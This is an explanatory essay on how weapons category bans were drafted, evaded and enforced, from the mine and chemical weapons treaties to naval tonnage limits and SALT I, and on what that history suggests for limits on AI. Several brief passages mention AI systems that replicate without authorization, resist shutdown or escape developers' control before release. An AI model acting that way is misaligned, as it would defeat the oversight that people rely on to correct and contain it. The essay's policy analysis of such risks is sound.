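# What bans on categories of weapons teach about limits on what AI systems may do

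## What is a category ban, and what would one on AI restrict?

In 1997 a large group of states agreed never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Since 2 December 2026 a European Union law has forbidden the supply and use of AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, often called "nudification" apps. Both rules ban a whole category instead of setting a quota. A state in the mine treaty may not keep a small reserve of mines for wartime, and a company may not offer even one nudification app.

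Rules of this form are category bans, which forbid every member of a defined class of weapon, use, action or capability rather than capping its quantity. States have written such bans on weapons since the nineteenth century, and have kept some and broken or evaded others. Campaigners, researchers and legislators now want similar bans for AI, and the weapons treaties offer the longest experience they can draw on. How much of that experience carries over depends a good deal on what each rule forbids and at what point.

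### Four kinds of arms control

Arms control includes more than bans on weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, use the term for any agreement between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, and they sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life to which each applies.

Some agreements deny access to the underlying technology, as in the standard case of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Others ban the weapon but not the technology. A member of the mine treaty, for example, may make explosives and fuses but may not turn them into anti-personnel mines. Other agreements allow the weapon but cap how many a state may have. New START did this for the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control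 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Still others regulate how armies use their weapons in war without restricting peacetime arsenals.

Bans on a weapon are clearly category bans, and caps are not. The NPT is a mixed case. It forbids nuclear weapons to every member except the five states that had tested one before 1967, so it is a category ban for all members but those five. Some rules on wartime use are category bans and others are not. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned all use of poison gas, so it is a category ban on a use. The maritime law of the same period only set conditions on submarines, which could sink merchant ships if they first surfaced, gave warning and took the crew aboard.

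A treaty can contain a number without capping how many weapons a country may have. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The range defined the banned class, and the permitted quantity within that class was zero.

### What a ban has to contain

A category ban needs a definition of what it forbids, a way to check that the parties comply, and a response when they don't. The mine treaty has all three, but some are much stronger than others. UNMAS, the United Nations' mine action service, publishes the text of the treaty, which is also called the Mine Ban Convention.

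The narrow definition covers mines designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It expressly excludes mines meant for vehicles, even those with a device that explodes if someone tampers with them.

The check is looser, with no routine inspections. Each state must report its stockpiles, minefields and destruction programmes within 180 days of joining and update the report every year. A state that suspects another of breaking the rules can ask it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the members can vote by simple majority to send up to nine experts, on at least 72 hours' notice. These are all forms of verification, the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping a rule. Verification does not have to involve visits, and some treaties have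 relied on national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and seismometers.

The response to violations is the weakest part of nearly every arms treaty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that no outside actor can force a state to comply, so states generally rely on reciprocity, with each complying because the others might stop if it doesn't. Even reciprocity is awkward under the mine treaty. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, so a state that uses them in response to another's violation also breaks the treaty.

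The EU's ban is enforced differently from a weapons treaty. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, anyone can complain or go to court, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Because states have no regulator above them as companies do, the weapons record is better evidence about enforcing an AI treaty between governments than about enforcing an AI law within one jurisdiction. Its lessons about definitions apply to both, because companies and states alike read a text for what it leaves out.

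### Ways to draw the line

Drafters have used five main ways to separate the forbidden from the permitted.

- By purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids any toxic chemical that a state holds for a hostile purpose, whichever chemical it is. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.
- By number: the INF Treaty's range limits.
- By design feature: the mine treaty's test of whether a person can set the mine off.
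- By list: the Chemical Weapons Convention also has schedules, annexed lists of chemicals that decide what members must declare and open to inspection.
- By context of use: the 1907 Hague Convention prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities and left the same bombs lawful elsewhere.

Most real rules mix these, and some are hard to place. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a ban on an intended use. It could also be classed as a ban on design features, since the test is what the maker built the weapon to do, regardless of how a soldier later uses it.

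The EU's nudification ban is even more mixed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such images, which is a line by purpose. It also bars systems whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards, which is closer to a line by design. Consent adds a line by context, because the same picture can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person shown agreed to it.

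Wherever a ban draws the line, somebody will look for a leak, meaning a way to get the forbidden effect without breaking the text, or to break the text without being seen. The earliest well-known case involves an 1899 declaration that outlawed poison gas delivered by projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at Ypres in 1915, its troops released the gas from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre point out was technically allowed.

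### The treaties in outline

The table gives the agreements that matter most for the comparison with AI. Years are those of signature or adoption.

| Treaty | Year | What it forbids | Inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases | 1899 | Projectiles that spread poison gas | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Battleships above a set tonnage; also caps total fleets | No |
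| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all members but five | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Biological agents and toxins held for hostile purposes | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Missile defences beyond a few fixed sites | No; national technical means |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes |
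| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Toxic chemicals held for hostile purposes | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 | Lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | No |
| Mine Ban Convention | 1997 | Mines that a person's presence or touch sets off | Not routine; yearly reports, and fact-finding missions by vote |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Most weapons that scatter small explosive bomblets | No; yearly reports |

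Inspection is less common than one might expect, and it is concentrated in nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major non-nuclear ones since the Second World War. These are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

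### What a rule on AI could restrict

A ban on AI as such would be close to meaningless. Under the definition used in the EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which covers spam filters as well as chatbots. Lamberth and Scharre compare a rule of "No AI" to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". AI is also dual-use, and the same product often has both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and harmful ones. Proposals therefore target some narrower class of AI.

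A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so a model can drop out of the class without changing, because better ones appear. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, choosing actions and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For example, a chatbot that compares fares, fills in the forms and pays for a flight is an agent, while one that only explains how to book the flight is not much of one.

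Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Regulators like it because it is countable and because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which is hard to do by accident. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute behind frontier models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. Running a finished model takes far less, so control through computing power works best before training ends. However, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces changes over time. On one standard image-recognition test, the compute needed for a given score halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, so a threshold fixed in FLOP would have let through better models each year.

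A limit on AI can be one of three kinds. A use limit restricts the purposes for which people may deploy a system. An action limit restricts what the system itself may do while running. A capability limit restricts what the system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it.

The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of each of the first two ("red lines" is the campaigners' term for absolute prohibitions). One rule forbids people to deploy AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the software is able to do it. A police force that uses a compliant system to monitor a crowd breaks this rule. The other rule binds the system's design, so that an agent asked to look after a householder's security must never track the neighbours' movements, even on direct instruction. The agent could break this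 rule while carrying out an innocent request, because the breach lies in how it does the task.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists three things a red line might restrict: "use cases, behaviors or capabilities". Many writers list only unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours, including the World Economic Forum (2025) and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign that has asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The longer list seems better, because the campaign explains "behaviors" as what AI systems can do, and its examples include a capability, that of replicating themselves without human authorization. A model that knows how to make a dangerous pathogen but reliably refuses to tell anyone would satisfy a limit on actions and fail a limit on capabilities. That difference would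 matter in practice if someone stole the model and trained it to stop refusing.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities, with developers having to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market. Governance in the twenty jurisdictions matches that debate poorly. Negotiators would find little national practice to borrow from in the areas where the potential harm is greatest.

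Bans also differ in when they apply. A restriction on development forbids making the thing. A restriction on deployment lets a developer make it but forbids releasing it or putting it to use. The mine treaty covers every stage from development to use. The EU's nudification ban covers only deployment. Its preamble leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate images, and the prohibition applies only once a system reaches the market. The Global Call's examples include both kinds of restriction. It would prohibit deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction and developing systems that nobody can shut down at once if human control fails.

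When harm comes only through use, a deployment rule is less burdensome and interferes less with research. But it assumes that an undeployed model will stay under its developer's control. Lamberth and Scharre cite Meta's language model LLaMA, which leaked onto the message board 4chan even though Meta had restricted access to it. If a sufficiently capable system could escape its developers' control before any release, as some people fear, a deployment rule would come too late.

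*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would forbid states from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Because nobody can be sure which further step would produce such a system, the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. The ban therefore has to start well short of superintelligence, and it covers some work that would have turned out to be harmless.

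## Can a rule forbid a purpose instead of an object? Chemical and biological weapons

The states that signed the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* at The Hague in 1899 promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Besides leaving the gap that Germany used at Ypres, this wording did not cover shells that spread gas but also had another purpose. The promise also stopped binding any state in a war once a state that had not signed joined the fighting.

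In October 1914, German gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that packed an irritant powder around ordinary shrapnel balls, so gas was not their sole object. The irritant was ineffective, as were the gas shells that Germany fired at Russian troops the following January, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber instead opened storage cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine to the French lines. Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* puts the release at more than 160 tons from almost 6,000 cylinders, and the French dead at over 1,000.

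German authorities claimed that gas from canisters did not breach the declaration, a defence that World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* calls disingenuous. The argument reached the British parliament within four weeks. According to Hansard (1915), the official record of debates, a member asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. The minister, Harold Tennant, conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but answered that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition". Germany relied on the declaration's literal wording while Tennant relied on its purpose, and no court existed to settle the dispute.

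Closing the loophole with better drafting would have deprived Germany of an excuse, but it probably wouldn't have kept gas out of the war. The Hague rules on land warfare also forbade poison in general terms, and later in the war both sides fired huge numbers of gas shells, which was close to what the declaration banned.

### How drafters arrived at purpose

After the First World War, governments wanted to stop states from preparing for gas warfare as well as waging it, but their experts told them that preventing preparation was impossible. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's website, The Trench, describes the advice a subcommittee gave the Washington naval conference in January 1922. The experts reported that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases, and that nobody could restrict the manufacture of several war gases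 because they had growing peacetime uses. They proposed banning the use of gas against cities but still allowing armies to use it against each other.

The politicians overruled them and agreed to ban all use of gas in war. That treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban. Zanders (2026) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol was part of the laws of war and did not stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons.

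To ban stockpiles, drafters had to say which peacetime chemistry counted as preparation for war. A special commission on chemical and biological weapons gave an answer in a May 1932 report. According to slides published by The Trench (2018), the commission wanted a definition that would cover every toxic chemical, including tear gas and chemicals not yet invented, so it declined to define a chemical weapon by a substance's toxicity, lethality or chemical composition.

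Events soon supported the commission's decision not to rely on chemical composition. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, which a list of banned substances drawn up in 1932 would not have included. Nerve agents are far deadlier than any chemical weapon used in the First World War.

### The test in the two treaties

The commission's solution became known as the general purpose criterion, though neither treaty that uses it contains the phrase. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article names no particular germ, so a laboratory may hold anthrax to test a vaccine, and a state that grows a harmless-looking microbe for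 a hostile purpose breaks the treaty.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The text is published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that administers the treaty.

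A toxic chemical, for this purpose, is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, which would include burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
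- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Phosgene shows how the test works. It caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use it to make polycarbonate plastic and the ingredients of polyurethane foam. Suppose a plastics plant makes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and consumes all of it on site. The phosgene is lawful because its purpose is industrial and the quantity matches the plant's plastic output. If the army then fills artillery shells with two tonnes of it, those two tonnes are a chemical weapon.

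The shells are weapons too, because the treaty counts chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment "together or separately". A shell specifically designed to spread phosgene is illegal even when it is empty.

Now suppose the army keeps its two tonnes in plain cylinders and says they are for testing gas masks. Protection is a permitted purpose, but testing masks takes small amounts, so two tonnes would be very hard to justify. The wording on types and quantities therefore lets an inspector rely on measurements when nobody will admit to a hostile intention. The design test in the EU's nudification ban works similarly.

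The test of types and quantities has limits, because two tonnes missing from a chemical plant that makes 50,000 could look like an accounting error. The test is weaker still for biology, because microbes multiply. A vial that easily passes as a research sample can seed a large fermenter within days, so a small stock of a pathogen is poor evidence of a peaceful purpose.

### Why the treaty also needs lists

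A purpose test settles what is illegal, but it doesn't help an inspector choose which of the world's many thousands of chemical plants to visit, and it is little help to a plant manager who needs to know which forms to fill in. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses both problems with three schedules, which sort chemicals roughly by the danger they pose and by how much legitimate industry uses them. The thresholds below come from the treaty's annexes and apply to a single plant or facility over a year.

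| Schedule | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Nearly all production; laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine are exempt | All declared facilities |
| 2: some commercial use | BZ (an incapacitating drug); thiodiglycol (used in inks and in making mustard gas) | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
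| 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Above 30 tonnes produced | Above 200 tonnes produced |

Besides guiding inspections, Schedule 1 restricts the chemicals it lists. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and they may be used only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. A company can't make sarin for ordinary industrial use, even if its intentions are honest.

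The other two schedules mainly cover declarations, inspections and trade. The plastics plant in the earlier example would have to declare its phosgene and accept inspections, which would not imply that it had done anything wrong. The treaty also requires declarations from plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

A parenthesis in Article II says that the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". The definition of a toxic chemical applies whether or not a chemical is listed. Officials and companies can easily forget this distinction because they work with the list every day and rarely have to think about the general definition.

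### Novichok, the nerve agent missing from the list

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed late in the Cold War. For years they appeared in memoirs and technical articles but were not listed in the schedules. Kelle, a former OPCW official, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into them in 2011 and found nothing that reliably confirmed their structure or properties. The paper also notes that the schedules did not change between 1997 and 2020.

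On 4 March 2018 someone used one of these agents in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed a woman. Britain blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any of the three schedules.

The poisoning was still a use of chemical weapons, because the agent was a toxic chemical and attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. The missing entry affected monitoring. Factories and laboratories had no duty to declare the agent as a Schedule 1 chemical, and the one-tonne cap did not apply. The OPCW's shared database of chemical signatures also lacked data that investigators would have wanted.

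The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018. Russia put forward a rival package, which the OPCW's Executive Council voted down, and Russia then objected to the Western proposal. The full membership adopted the Western proposal and a revised Russian one in November 2019, about 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning. The changes took effect in June 2020.

The drafters did try to anticipate new variants. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the Western proposal, lists two families of chemicals instead of particular molecules. Each entry gives a core structure and covers versions with attached carbon chains of up to ten atoms, so a chemist can't produce an unlisted chemical just by adding one carbon to a short chain.

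In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The agent in his samples was again unlisted, and Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to apply a general prohibition, and recommends that states reaffirm the general purpose criterion. The Navalny case supports that view, because the general definition covered the new agent without any change.

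### Chlorine, the weapon nobody could list

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction. In spring 2014, while that work was still under way, reports emerged that helicopters were dropping containers of chlorine on opposition areas.

OPCW investigators confirmed repeated use of chlorine and later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, despite the government's denials. The deadliest was at Douma in April 2018. The investigators concluded that gas from two cylinders dropped on apartment buildings there had killed 43 people.

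Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and adding it would have achieved little. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for plastics and for treating drinking water, and a city at war still needs clean water. An attack requires only a few hundred kilograms, too little to notice in any declaration. Syria could therefore keep chlorine lawfully after surrendering its nerve agents and use it for some of the same purposes. This is close to substitution, in which a party gets around a ban by using something permitted for the same end. The difference is that the chlorine was no longer permitted once someone intended it for a bomb, because that intent made it a chemical weapon.

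Germany could at least argue in 1915 that its gas cylinders were legal, but Syria had no such argument and denied the attacks instead. The purpose test had closed the loophole, but it could not provide advance warning and did not protect the people in Douma.

### Tear gas: lawful for police, forbidden in battle

The rule for riot control agents depends on who uses the chemical and in what setting. Article II defines them as unlisted chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them because law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but Article I forbids states to use them "as a method of warfare".

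A government may use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy soldiers. One reason for this seemingly odd rule is that troops rarely use tear gas by itself in battle. They use it to drive people out of shelter and then shoot them. Another reason is the risk of escalation. A soldier under attack has no time to tell whether a cloud contains an irritant or a nerve agent, so commanders may respond with something worse.

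The treaty does not define "method of warfare", and states have disagreed about borderline cases. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) notes that the United States still recognises operational military roles for irritants. A 1975 US executive order allows them, for example, to rescue downed aircrew or when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack.

The war in Ukraine is a much clearer case. The OPCW (2024) investigated an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, where Ukrainian border guards heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look found a grenade and noticed a pungent smell that came with about five minutes of streaming eyes. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

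In its second report, the OPCW (2025) said that all the grenades collected from dugouts at two further positions had contained CS or traces of it. Its third, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covered an attack near Mariivka and again identified CS in two grenades, in the ground around them and, at very low levels, on the remains of a drone. These reports established which chemical was present and that the chain of custody was sound, but they did not name the side responsible. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* noted this omission at the time of the second report.

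In November 2026, Ukraine's own investigators concluded that Russian forces had dropped the Illinka grenade, relying partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes this as the first investigation to tie the gas to Russia's military. The OPCW assessed Ukraine's procedures as consistent with its own standards. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks* (2026) explains that this assessment is not an endorsement of the investigators' conclusion.

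Ukraine says Russian forces have used munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals in more than 14,000 cases since 2022, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Meduza reports that soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of these cases. In an earlier statement (2025), Ukraine reported 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025 and acknowledged that the great majority involved munitions of unspecified types.

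The laboratories have tested samples from only a handful of these incidents. The presence of CS at several Ukrainian positions is therefore well established, but the total number of incidents comes from Ukraine's own records. Reuters has also reported Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to force Ukrainians out of their trenches and into the line of fire, which gives some outside support for a wider pattern.

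Russia denies using illegal munitions. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reported that he also accused Ukraine of using riot control agents and chloropicrin. The United States had made the same accusation against Russia in 2024. Chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is on Schedule 3, so it can't count as a riot control agent under the treaty.

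*Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 25 November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and said the next steps should include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW.

Neither government argues that tear gas is acceptable in battle, but the ban is hard to enforce because states may legally own the gas. Members have to tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, but not how much. Finding crates of CS grenades in a Russian or Ukrainian depot would prove very little. Investigators have to show that someone used a grenade in combat and identify who did, while working on a front line under shellfire.

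### Sedatives and the limits of "law enforcement"

The exception for law enforcement also caused trouble. The treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" suggests that police may use toxic chemicals for other tasks. The treaty does not specify which chemicals or which tasks.

In October 2002 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. Russian forces pumped an aerosol sedative into the building before storming it, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the sedative. British government chemists later found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two drugs related to the opioid fentanyl, on survivors' clothing.

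Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement, which it was on a plain reading. But the method is dangerous because people in a gas-filled hall inhale very different amounts, and a concentration that makes one person drowsy can stop another's breathing. An anaesthetist, by contrast, adjusts the dose for each patient and watches their breathing. Critics also worried that a police programme would give a state stocks, delivery devices and trained staff that an army could use.

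In December 2021, OPCW members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the permitted purpose of law enforcement. Russia voted against it. Tear gas stayed lawful for police because it irritates the eyes and airways and does not sedate the brain.

The decision came 19 years after the theatre siege and narrowed the meaning of an exception in the treaty without changing its text. It covers sedatives in aerosol form but doesn't address other ways of giving them, such as darts. The treaty's rule is based on purpose, but it still needed a clarification about a specific object and how people deliver it.

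### Who decides what something is for

A purpose test has the great advantage of covering inventions its drafters never imagined. The Navalny agent was illegal as a weapon from the day someone first made it for that use, and a new toxin or a new way of spreading one would be too. A state can't avoid the ban by redesigning a molecule, though doing so may draw less attention from inspectors. The test also leaves industry largely free, so factories can keep using substances like phosgene that a complete ban would deny them.

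The drawback of banning a purpose is that somebody has to judge intent, and honest observers can disagree about the same work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and had planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said the work was defensive because the country needed to know what it might face. They may well have been telling the truth, but a rival government would have had trouble distinguishing those projects from the early stages of a weapons programme. The Soviet Union had already exploited this ambiguity by hiding a vast biological weapons effort behind civilian research.

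National courts face the opposite danger, that a broad definition covers far too much. In the United States, Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of a former friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. They had a good case under the wording of the statute, which closely follows Article II, because the chemicals were toxic and Bond's purpose was certainly not peaceful. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime.

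## What happens when the line is a number? Warships and missiles

A numerical limit avoids arguments about intent. Anyone with a dry dock can check whether a warship weighs more than 10,000 tons without knowing how its owner plans to use it. Governments have used numbers to limit warships, missile launchers and missile exports, and each time builders moved some of their effort to things the number did not cover. This mattered much more in some cases than in others.

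### The Washington Naval Treaty and the 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships that none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers, to 35,000 tons each and 16-inch guns. It capped each country's total tonnage of these ships at 525,000 for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. With a few named exceptions, no country could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

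The treaty let a navy build as many cruisers and other smaller warships as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the negotiators argued over a cap on total numbers but gave up, and they based the size limit on an existing class of British cruiser.

Cruisers scouted for the fleet and hunted or protected merchant ships. Before the war, navies had been moving towards small, fast cruisers. After 1922 the major navies built up to the limit instead, because a smaller ship would be outgunned by a rival's ship built to the limit. This is crowding at a threshold, where the maximum a rule allows becomes the norm.

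The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), an essay written at the time, implies that about seventy of these ships had been built or planned worldwide. It calls them a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", but also a poor one, too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to survive near battleships. Its main complaint is that a treaty meant to cut spending had started a new round of it, because each new type of warship forces rivals to build something that can beat it.

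Japan gained the most from the gap. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada's judgement that Japan led the world in heavy cruisers and intended them as "substitutes" for battleships.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 was meant to close the gap by setting separate tonnage limits for heavy cruisers and for light ones, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives Japan's limits as 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones. Japan had already committed its heavy tonnage, so it gave its next class, the Mogami, fifteen 6.1-inch guns per ship and counted them as light cruisers. It declared the ships at 8,500 tons each, but they displaced about 11,000.

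From 1939 Japan replaced those guns with ten 8-inch ones, which turned the ships into heavy cruisers. Japan had left the treaties by then, so the new guns broke no rule, although the false tonnage had broken one earlier. According to Military Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, the designers had planned to swap the guns from the start. *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from the American Division of Naval Intelligence, lists 8,500 tons as "official" and 14,000 as "estimated". The estimate includes weight that Japan added during the refit.

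Other navies cheated too. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia went into a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British could see that it weighed well over 10,000 tons. The United States used a special allowance to convert two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The finished ships weighed about 36,000 tons each, and the navy justified the excess with a clause that let countries add 3,000 tons of protection to their existing battleships.

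Even when countries reported a ship's weight honestly, the figure depended on how the treaty defined it. The treaty used "standard displacement", which includes the crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel or spare boiler water. Two ships with the same standard displacement could therefore differ a good deal in actual weight when they put to sea.

Any member could end the treaty at the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan, whose navy had resented its lower ratio from the beginning, gave notice in December 1934. Scharre and Lamberth count 14 years of naval limits. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits in 1936, with a clause that raised them if Japan stayed out, but war soon made them irrelevant.

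### SALT I counted launchers and left out warheads

By the late 1960s American engineers had worked out how to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The technology is known as MIRV, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which included an interim agreement on offensive missiles. That agreement did not mention MIRV.

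*SALT I* (1972) limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. Its first article bars both sides from starting to build new fixed silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the frozen totals at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, and notes that bombers and warhead numbers were left out. Launchers were the natural thing to count because the two sides relied on satellites for verification, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

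This allowed the United States to double its land-based warheads between 1969 and the end of 1975 without adding a silo. In 1969 its 1,054 silos held 1,044 warheads, one per missile except for ten missiles that carried emergency radio transmitters. By the end of 1975, 550 of the silos held a new missile, Minuteman III, with up to three warheads. That made 1,650 warheads, and the older missiles added 494, for a total of 2,144.

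Submarines added more. The table adds the land and submarine figures from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, and leaves out bombers.

| | End of 1972 | End of 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| US missile warheads | 4,028 | 7,232 |
| US warheads per launcher | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,050 | 2,391 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 2,005 | 6,003 |
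| Soviet warheads per launcher | 1.0 | 2.5 |

At the end of the decade, the two sides together had 9% more launchers and more than twice as many warheads. The Soviet launcher total rose because the agreement let Moscow finish submarines already under construction and replace old silos with submarine tubes.

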